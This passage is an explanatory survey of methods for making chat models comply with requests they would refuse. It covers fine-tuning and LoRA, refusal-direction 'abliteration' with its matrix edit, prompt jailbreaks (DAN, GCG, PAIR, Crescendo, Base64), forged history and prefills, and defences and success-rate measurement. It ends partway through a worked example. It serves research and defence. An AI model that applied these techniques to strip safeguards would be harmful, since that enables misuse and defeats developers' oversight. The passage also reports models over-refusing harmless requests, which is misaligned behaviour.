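# Three ways to make a language model comply with requests it would refuse: changed weights, jailbreak prompts and forged conversation history

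## How a chat model comes to refuse, and what an attacker can change

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to converse. It answers questions and follows instructions, but refuses some requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or malicious software. A jailbreak is any method that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) uses the word about as broadly, for any method that circumvents a system's safety protocols.

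An attacker can get a chat model to comply with a request it would refuse by changing the model's weights (the weights route), rewording the request (the prompt route), or giving the model a false record of what it has already said (the history route). All three depend on how a chat model produces text and on how late in training it learns to refuse.

### Where refusal comes from

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again, repeating this several hundred times for a long answer. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its neural network. Training adjusts these weights, which stay fixed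 during ordinary use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two stages of training. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. It produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular tendency to refuse requests. Post-training then adapts the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on chosen examples, including harmful requests answered with refusals to teach it to refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises the others.

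The effect of the second stage is easy to measure when a developer has released both the base and chat versions of a model. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two such pairs and had GPT-4 judge the outputs. The base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, and the chat version to none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%. The Llama chat model began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

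Post-training teaches the model to refuse some requests, but it does not delete what the model would need to answer them, so a jailbreak can still elicit an answer. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) point out in *Sockpuppetting* that fine-tuning leaves the underlying knowledge encoded in the model, and nobody yet has a reliable way to remove chosen knowledge afterwards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work showing that post-training often suppresses unwanted knowledge and behaviour without robustly removing it.

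### One sequence of tokens

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, emphasizes that a model trained for chat still only continues a single sequence of tokens. A chat template, a short piece of formatting code, produces that sequence from a list of messages, each with a role. The system message holds standing instructions from whoever runs the service, user messages come from the person, and assistant messages hold the model's replies. The template adds special tokens to mark each message's role and end, and joins the messages in order. After the last user message, it usually adds a marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model writes from there until it produces a token that ends the answer. Without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

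Each developer chooses its own markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different ones even though they are built on the same base model, and *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) notes that the template for Google's Gemma-2 has no system role at all. In every template, the markers give the role of a piece of text but no evidence of who wrote it. An assistant message that the model generated and one that somebody typed both arrive as the same sort of tokens between the same markers. Models also tend to continue in line with what the assistant has apparently said so far. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis call this self-consistency (unrelated to the sampling method of the same name) and trace it to pre-training, which teaches a model to write coherent continuations.

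The model also doesn't remember a conversation from one message to the next. The earlier turns have to be sent again with each new message, and on many services the client (the customer's own program) sends them. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes an API that is stateless by default, so the client sends the full conversation with every request. OpenAI also documents its text generation requests as independent and stateless. Russinovich and Salem attribute this design to scalability and efficiency, since storing every user's chats on the server is expensive.

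The client therefore decides what the history contains. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that they can write these messages themselves. OpenAI lets a customer continue a conversation stored on its servers by giving its identifier, and Google's newer Interactions API stores the history on the server by default, but both companies still accept a history that the client sends. Checking who wrote that history requires an extra step.

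### The probability of an answer

Write $s$ for the system prompt, $h$ for the history, $x$ for the current request, $\theta$ for the weights, and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer. The probability that the model gives exactly that answer is

$$P(y \mid s, h, x; \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid s, h, x, y_{<t}; \theta)$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the answer tokens before position $t$. In words, multiply together the probability of each token, given everything that precedes it and given the weights. The product is old; *JULI* (2025), a paper on jailbreaks, credits it to Bengio and colleagues (2003). Papers often treat all that comes before the answer as one input. It is worth splitting up because different people control the parts.

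As a harmless example, suppose a publisher trains a chat model never to name the murderer in a detective novel. The model could supply the name, because its pre-training data included plenty of Agatha Christie's work, but when asked who killed Roger Ackroyd, it apologises and declines to answer.

An attacker can change the weights $\theta$, either by training the model further on questions about other novels, each paired with an answer that names the culprit, or by editing the weights directly. The model then names the culprit when asked the same question with the same history.

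A jailbreak prompt changes $x$ and leaves the model as the publisher made it. For example, the user says she finished the book last night and is checking the answers for a quiz, or asks for a sample exam essay on the solution.

The history route changes assistant text and leaves the weights and the question unchanged. In a fabricated turn, the sender adds to $h$ a complete assistant message that the model never wrote, here one promising to discuss endings freely. In a prefill, the sender sets the first tokens of the current answer $y$, here to "The murderer is", and the model continues from there.

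An example with invented numbers shows why a prefill can have such a large effect. Suppose that after refusal training, the model has a one in a thousand chance of opening its answer with "The murderer is", and that the name follows those words nine times in ten. Without a prefill, the model gives the name in this way about nine times in ten thousand. If those words are prefilled, the model no longer has to produce the unlikely opening itself, and the rate rises to nine in ten. The example fits real models to the extent that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which Qi and colleagues call shallow alignment.

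### Boundary cases

A user might start by asking about Christie's plotting in general, move on to unreliable narrators, and ask for the name in the sixth question. Although each turn adds to the history, this is still the prompt route, because the attacker wrote only the user messages and the model wrote its own replies. The accumulated history can still help the attack succeed. *Automating Deception* (2025) compared multi-turn jailbreaks with and without the conversation history on seven models, and found markedly higher success against OpenAI's GPT models when the history was included. If a client edits one of the model's genuine replies before sending it back, the attack becomes an example of the history route.

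An opening such as "Sure, here is" can belong to the prompt route or the history route, depending on whether the model generated it. Some prompt attacks append a string to the request that makes the model likely to begin its answer this way. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis instead insert the opening directly, and this prefill belongs to the history route. Text inserted into the separate reasoning that some models write before they answer also belongs to the history route, and Hugging Face's software lets a developer prefill that field too.

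The system prompt $s$ and the sampling settings can also be changed, but neither is part of the three routes. Whoever writes the system prompt controls it, and sampling settings such as temperature affect how software draws tokens from the model's probabilities.

### Who can alter what

| Position | What this person can alter | Routes open |
|---|---|---|
| Chat user, on a website or app | The request | Prompt |
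| API customer | System prompt, history and request; on some models the start of the answer | Prompt, history |
| Fine-tuning customer | The same, and the weights indirectly, through training examples | All three, the weights only through the provider's service |
| Holder of the weights | Everything, including the template and the sampling | All three |

The chat service applies the template, so whatever the chat user types goes into a user message. Anthropic's instructions show that an ordinary API customer can write past assistant turns without access to the model's internals, although *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) associates changing the model's own tokens with such access. Prefills are more restricted. Anthropic's interface accepts them for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for the rest.

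A fine-tuning customer never handles the weights. She uploads labelled examples of the output she wants, and the provider runs the training. Google Cloud says its service produces a new model that combines newly learned parameters with the original model. This kind of access is becoming less common. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

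Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the chat template or the safety classifiers (separate models that screen for harmful content) that a provider would use when hosting it. In *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 30 harmful requests to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In the normal format, with default sampling, the model answered none of them. When the researchers removed the template and inserted reasoning as if the model had produced it, the model answered 23.3%, with its weights unchanged.

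Security papers usually describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they define these terms differently. Lin and colleagues' white-box attacker cannot change the weights, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes the ability to fine-tune in white-box access and allows some fine-tuning under grey-box access. The four positions in the table are less ambiguous.

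### Attack success rate

The main result of most jailbreak experiments is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under an attack, according to a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases to match, a classifier, or another language model with grading instructions. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on adversarial testing and found the measure in 66. Twenty-three of the 76 did not define harm, and only five had developed their own definition.

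An attack's measured success rate depends on the judge, even when the answers being scored are the same. Wan and colleagues collected 1,040 answers from two Llama models under GCG, an attack that automatically searches for a string to append to the request, and scored them with eight judges. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One author labelled the answers by hand and got 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. A judge that graded from 1 to 5 gave 4.6% when the threshold for success was 3 and 1.3% when it was 5. OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama-3 look more vulnerable than Llama-2, at 7.7% against 3.5%, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

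Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put the difficulty into a formula. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the rate one should expect to observe is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts. Both can differ from model to model. In their example two systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet one comes out at 60% and the other at 46%.

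Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found, for instance, one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly breach OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests on political activities. A high score on such a set may be weak evidence about safety.

The number of attempts per request can matter more than either. One paper reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG on Llama 2 13B, but it took the best of 392 answers per request for its own method and a single answer for GCG. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%, of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B plain requests, with no attack, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier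 comparison with a somewhat different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88%. Lin and colleagues' 23.3% also counts only single answers. When they searched the model's likely answers for at least one success, the same attack reached 73.3%.

Their analysis covers only prompting attacks, so comparing routes needs even more care. Very large differences still seem reliable. All eight of Wan and colleagues' judges rated GCG far below an attack that suppresses the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activations associated with refusing. The gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points, depending on the judge.

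## 2022 to 2024: jailbreaks written as prompts

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its users soon began sharing prompts that got around its refusals. The best known, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), instructs the model at length to play a character with no restrictions. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt. Most of the 803 accounts that shared them did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

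The researchers combined the jailbreaks with questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. The five most effective prompts succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one had been online for more than 240 days. The choice of questions accounts for part of the overall success, though. Across six models, the jailbreaks succeeded most often on political lobbying (86%) and legal opinions (79%), where an answer often does little harm.

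OpenAI responded with a new safeguard. About 71% of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time against the version of ChatGPT released on November 6, 2023. But when Shen and colleagues changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the prompts' success rate rose from 48% to 86%, which suggests that the safeguard depended heavily on exact wording.

### Why safety training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Their attacker could not change the system prompt or the message history, so the attacks were limited to jailbreak prompts. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's adversarial testing, tried each with about 30 jailbreak methods, and labelled the answers by hand.

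Competing objectives arise because developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can make the first two aims conflict with the third, for example by telling the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it, and text that begins with an agreement rarely continues with a refusal. To test whether the agreement mattered, Wei and colleagues replaced it with "Hello!", and GPT-4's rate of harmful answers fell from 22% to 6%. Another prompt ruled out apologies, disclaimers and other common features of refusals. It succeeded 25% of the time, but never when the researchers reversed the rules.

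Mismatched generalisation arises because pre-training covers many more kinds of text than safety training. GPT-4 can read Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits, but its safety training probably included few harmful requests written that way. When Wei and colleagues encoded the request and asked for an encoded answer, GPT-4 complied 34% of the time. Its greater capability made it more vulnerable to this attack than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not follow the encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied only 3% of the time, and 91% of its answers were unclear.

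| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening requested | 22% | 0% |
| "Hello!" requested instead | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal wording forbidden | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Most effective role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Most effective combination of methods | 94% | 81% |

With 32 requests, the difference between 22% and 6% is only seven answers against two. The evidence for the combined attack is stronger, since it also succeeded on 93% of 317 further requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. The researchers had not seen these requests when they designed the attack.

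Role-play attacks never worked on Claude, probably because it had been trained against them. But Claude also refused a harmless question in the same role-play format, and for each of the 32 requests at least one other method still worked. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They could confirm their explanations only indirectly, because neither company had published its training data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returns to mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model can resist individually.

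### Searching for an affirmative opening

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, replaced human ingenuity with a search. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), leaves the request $x$ as it is and adds a suffix $a$, usually 20 tokens long. The attacker chooses a target opening $y^\star$ that agrees to the request and restates it, then looks for the suffix that minimises

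$$\mathcal{L}(a) = -\log P(y^\star \mid s, h, x \,\|\, a; \theta)$$

where $x \,\|\, a$ is the request followed by the suffix. The lower this loss, the more likely the model is to begin with the target opening. The opening restates the request because a target of "Sure" alone could lead the search to a suffix that simply asks for a joke.

Tokens are discrete, so the search cannot adjust them gradually. At each step it uses the gradient, an estimate of how replacing each token would change the loss, to list promising replacements. It then tests 512 of them and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The original experiments ran 500 steps. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's weights, although the attack does not change them.

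GCG thus uses the prompt to elicit an opening that a prefill would insert directly. In the detective-novel example, a suffix would be chosen to raise the one-in-a-thousand chance that the model opens with "The murderer is", whereas a prefill supplies those words. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis doubt that this fully explains why GCG works. It often succeeds even when the model never writes the exact target, and some of the answers they saw suggest that the suffix worked like an ordinary jailbreak, for instance as a request for encrypted text. They think the opening sometimes causes the model to comply and sometimes only helps the search find prompts that make it comply.

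Zou and colleagues reported success rates of 99% on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B-Chat when they optimised a separate suffix for each request. A single suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 98 of 100 new requests with Vicuna and 84 with Llama-2. Suffixes found on open-weight models also worked on hosted models whose weights the attacker could not access. Across 388 requests, they succeeded on 86.6% with GPT-3.5, 46.9% with GPT-4, 66.0% with PaLM-2 and 2.1% with Claude 2. These figures count a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. The best short suffix alone reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5.

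In January 2026, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that GCG, run separately on each of 100 requests, did little better than no attack on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B. Inserting the opening of the reply directly worked far more often. They say GCG may have done poorly because their settings differed from the original ones, but they think it more likely that newer models are better trained against known jailbreaks.

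Other results for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat suggest that test conditions also matter a great deal. GCG's reported success rate on this one model ranges from 2% to 56%, so newer training cannot explain the difference. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of tests for attacks and defences, reported 31.8%. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reported 2% using the original code and the same number of steps, but with different requests and a different judge.

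### Attacks written by another model

Chao and colleagues designed PAIR, an attack that needs neither the target's weights nor a person to write the prompts. An attacker model writes a version of the request and sends it to the target, and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the answer and the score and tries again. Its instructions include approaches such as logical argument, appeals to authority and role-play. Each attempt starts a new conversation with the target.

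PAIR made at most 90 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. It succeeded on 88% of the requests with Vicuna-13B, 73% with Gemini Pro, 51% with GPT-3.5 and 48% with GPT-4, but only 4% with Llama-2 and none with Claude 2.1. A successful attack on GPT-4 took about 24 queries on average, whereas GCG used about 256,000 model evaluations per request on the open models. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as the judge because it rarely counted a harmless answer as a success. It had also missed 47% of the successful jailbreaks in a comparison with human labels, so the true rates may have been higher.

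Later methods changed how the attacker model searched for prompts. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) had it refine several candidate prompts and discard the unpromising ones before sending any to the target. This succeeded on more than 80% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, with fewer queries than earlier methods. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) describes PAP, in which the attacker model draws on a catalogue of persuasion techniques. All these attacks produce readable text, which is harder to filter out than GCG's apparent gibberish.

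### Crescendo

In Crescendo, the attacker starts with a harmless question and builds on the model's replies until the model produces something it would have refused at the start. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) compares this to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone who grants a small favour becomes more likely to grant a larger one. Crescendo counts as a prompt jailbreak rather than forged conversation history because the model wrote the replies itself.

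They tested the effect with a mild example on Llama-2 70B. They asked the model for a history of English profanity, then for the history of one swear word, and finally for a paragraph using that word, which they called only "it". Llama-2 usually began refusals with "I" and compliant answers with "Sure", so they estimated the chance of compliance from the probabilities of those two words. For the second request, the chance was 36.2% on its own and 99.99% after the first. For the final request, it was 99.9% after both earlier requests and 17.3% without the first. When the final request named the word instead of saying "it", the chance fell below 1%, even after both earlier requests.

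This single example measures only the start of an answer, but it shows how the model's own text can supply what the user never states, leaving little for a filter on user messages to find. The example also fits self-consistency.

Russinovich and colleagues automated the attack with GPT-4 as the attacker and tried 50 tasks ten times each, with up to ten rounds per conversation. At least one attempt succeeded for 98% of tasks on GPT-4 and 100% on Gemini Pro. The average success rate per attempt was 56.2% on GPT-4 and 82.6% on Gemini Pro, compared with 40.0% and 33.0% for PAIR. When the target refused, the program deleted the question from the target's history and tried another wording, as a person can do by editing a message in a chat window. This removed the refusal from the history but did not add any invented assistant text.

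The tasks in a separate manual test ranged from a drug recipe to a profanity-filled rant about inflation, and a success rate counts them equally. Kumari's November 2026 newspaper article *Explained* still uses DAN and Crescendo as examples, but it also describes a newer way to compare jailbreaks, in which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, grades cybersecurity jailbreaks by what they unlock, how broad that capability is, and how easily others can find and use them.

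Researchers also still use Crescendo for testing, as in *PsychoPass* (2026), which runs it for up to eight turns. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tried it on a model trained with "circuit breakers", which disrupt the model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. In earlier work, unfamiliar single-turn attacks on such a model succeeded an average of 3.8% of the time. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, although the model judging them sometimes made mistakes.

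### Early defences

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, which suggested an obvious filter. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, used a language model to calculate how improbable a prompt of $n$ tokens was:

$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The filter flags a prompt if its log perplexity exceeds a threshold, and a stricter version checks each ten-token stretch. The filter caught almost every GCG suffix but also flagged 6% of ordinary prompts, or 9% in the stricter version. An attacker who knew about the filter could search for more natural suffixes. About 20% of these got past the stricter version, but they succeeded much less often as jailbreaks. The filter has no obvious way to catch a fluent role-play prompt or a polite question in a Crescendo conversation.

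Jain and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it reached the target. On Vicuna-7B, this cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack, but it reduced the quality of ordinary answers by about 10%. Paraphrasing helped little with Alpaca-7B, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix.

Adversarial training, which trains a model to refuse examples of attacks, worked best when the examples resembled the attack. Jain and colleagues used harmful prompts written by people, because generating GCG suffixes throughout training would have taken too much computation. GCG still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time. *HarmBench* reduced the computation by keeping a pool of 180 suffixes and updating a few at a time during training. GCG then succeeded only 5.9% of the time. The model also resisted every other attack better, but the improvement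 was smaller against PAIR and *Tree of Attacks*, whose prompts look quite different from GCG's.

OpenAI tried to teach models whose instructions to follow. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above text from tools such as web search. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore or refuse lower-ranked instructions that conflicted with higher-ranked ones and to follow the rest. Robustness improved by up to 63% in their tests, and by more than 30% on jailbreaks, which they had deliberately left out of training. The model also more often refused harmless prompts that resembled attacks, and they expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

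The improvement on jailbreaks is hard to attribute to the ranking itself. Many jailbreaks do not contradict any earlier instruction, and the paper's appendix describes placing jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank. The training may just have made the model more likely to refuse text that looks like an attack.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels. A ranking by source still depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that this kind of training gives more influence to any text with a privileged label, whoever wrote it.

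Many defences also looked stronger than they were because researchers tested them against fixed collections of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that a model reads for a user. Attacks had almost never succeeded in the original tests of most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence used an automatically optimised prompt to block jailbreaks, and an attacker model trained by trial and error defeated it 98% of the time. A gradient-based attack reached 96%, even though Nasr and colleagues generally consider such attacks unreliable. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their results do not show that every defence can be broken with little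 of it. But in a competition with more than 500 participants, people found successful attacks in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had never worked.

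## 2023 to 2024: removing refusals by changing the weights

An attacker who changes a model's weights does the work once, and the altered model then answers plainly worded requests, whereas a jailbreak prompt has to succeed again in every new conversation. By 2023 many people could change a model's weights. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 and suggested that developers fine-tune them on their own examples. OpenAI had begun to offer fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo as a service. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) measured how such training affects refusals.

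They worked with Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose weights they could change themselves, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only by uploading examples to OpenAI. OpenAI's service let them choose only the number of passes through the data. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the rates below are the shares of answers that scored 5.

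### Harmful, identity-changing and ordinary data

The openly harmful data paired harmful requests with answers that complied. Qi and colleagues drew 10, 50 or 100 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset and made sure none overlapped with the test. Training on ten pairs cost less than $0.20 and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama reached 50.0% after ten pairs and 80.3% after 50. Developers use thousands or millions of examples in safety training, whereas the ten-pair run on Llama adjusted the weights only five times.

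The identity-changing data contained nothing harmful. Its ten handwritten conversations gave the model a new persona that always obeys, and showed it answering innocent requests with a fixed opening in which it agreed to comply. The attack combined role-play with an affirmative opening, both common in jailbreak prompts. Before training, neither model complied with any of the 330 requests when given the persona's instructions. After training, the same instructions worked on most of them.

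The ordinary data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers that developers use to make models more helpful. Training either model on either collection for one pass weakened its refusals, even with no attacker involved.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8%, 88.8% | 0.3%, 50.0% |
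| 100 harmful examples | 1.8%, 91.8% | 0.3%, 80.0% |
| 10 identity-changing examples, ten passes | 0%, 87.3% | 0%, 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each kind of data came with its own system prompt. Larger adjustments per training step and smaller batches of examples generally made the accidental damage worse. In every ordinary run, protection weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, perhaps because the original safety training had covered them less well.

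### Why a few examples are enough

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of chosen answers. Given $m$ examples, each with a system prompt $s_i$, a request $x_i$ and a target answer $y_i$, it looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log P(y_i \mid s_i, x_i; \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its negative logarithm is a sum, and the least likely tokens contribute most to it. In the detective-novel example, the model opens with "The murderer is" one time in a thousand and then gives the right name nine times in ten. With natural logarithms, the opening contributes about 6.9 to the sum and the name about 0.1, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the opening. The model already learned the name in pre-training, and becoming more likely to open this way helps with every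 novel, including those missing from the training data.

In real models too, a small change to the first few tokens seems able to undo much of the refusal training where alignment is shallow. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) cites a related proposal that fine-tuning puts a thin "wrapper" around a model and leaves its deeper workings much the same. On this account, further fine-tuning replaces a safety wrapper with a neutral one.

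The wrapper idea makes accidental damage less surprising, but it doesn't explain why some ordinary data does more damage than other ordinary data. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, approached this through the gradient, which gives the direction in which an example pushes the weights. If $\ell(z)$ is the loss on example $z$ and $\eta$ the size of the training step, then one step on $z$ reduces the loss on another example $z'$ by approximately

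$$\eta \, \langle \nabla_\theta \ell(z), \nabla_\theta \ell(z') \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for a dot product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. Training on a harmless example can therefore make a harmful answer more likely if both require similar changes to the weights.

He and colleagues used gradients to rank the examples in Alpaca, favouring those whose gradients resembled those of ten harmful answers and differed from those of refusals of the same requests. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100, its attack success rate rose from zero to 66.5%. Training on 100 random examples raised it to 13.0%, and training on the bottom 100 raised it to 3.8%. A simpler ranking, by similarity of internal activations, reached 71.0%, slightly more than the 65.8% they got from 100 openly harmful examples. On Dolly, however, this ranking reached only 31.8%, while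 the gradient ranking reached 53.3%. The gradients were more informative when He and colleagues computed them from just the first ten tokens of each answer, which also suggests that the opening matters most.

Many of the selected examples were lists or maths problems. The lists may resemble harmful examples partly because harmful instructions are often written as numbered lists, but it is less clear why maths problems would. A person checking the data for harmful content would have no reason to remove either type.

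### Low-rank adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight, and for a model with 70 billion of them the training needs far more memory than one graphics processor (GPU) has. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. Where a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, LoRA freezes $W$ and adds a second term:

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$, two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as $W$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $A$ has eight rows and $B$ has eight columns, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The frozen weights can also be stored at lower precision, which lets a 70-billion-parameter model fit into 70 to 80 gigabytes.

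*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) applied this method to a model ten times the size of Qi and colleagues' Llama. The work cost less than $200, including generating the training data, and used a single GPU. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests and the altered one refused 5. When 103 questions about copyright, a subject absent from the training data, were added, the altered model refused 1.9% of the total. A person read all 886 answers to catch refusals that the automatic check had missed, but the refusal counts do not measure how useful the harmful answers were. The altered model's scores on two general tests of knowledge and reasoning rose by a hundredth.

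*Badllama 3* (2024) reports that the computing time needed to remove refusals fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, standard methods took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50, and newer ones cut the time to 30 minutes. The resulting adapter is a file of under 100 megabytes that anyone can attach to their own copy of the model, so only one person has to do the training.

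Training a small adapter instead of all the weights does not make fine-tuning safer. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that models fine-tuned with adapters lost more safety than models fully fine-tuned on the same data. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the harmful examples, which suggests that the adapters had learned more from a small number of them.

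### The refusal direction

Fine-tuning finds a change to the weights by trial and correction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) calculated one directly from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. At each token, the model keeps a long list of these numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to them. One can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

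They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens between the request and the answer. They then averaged each group and subtracted:

$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Dividing $d$ by its length gives a vector $r$ of length one, the refusal direction. Each layer and token position gives its own candidate for $r$. Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate that best suppressed refusal when they erased it and best induced refusal when they added it, with little other effect on the model.

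The experiments covered 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction while the models ran made them answer harmful requests they had nearly always refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

To make the erasure permanent, they edited every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

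$$W' = (I - r r^{\top})\,W$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and $r r^{\top}$ picks out the part of a vector that lies along $r$. The edit subtracts that part from the matrix's output. Practitioners call this edit and its later variants abliteration.

Two dimensions are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is $(4, 5)$ for harmful requests and $(1, 1)$ for harmless ones. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and

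$$I - r r^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

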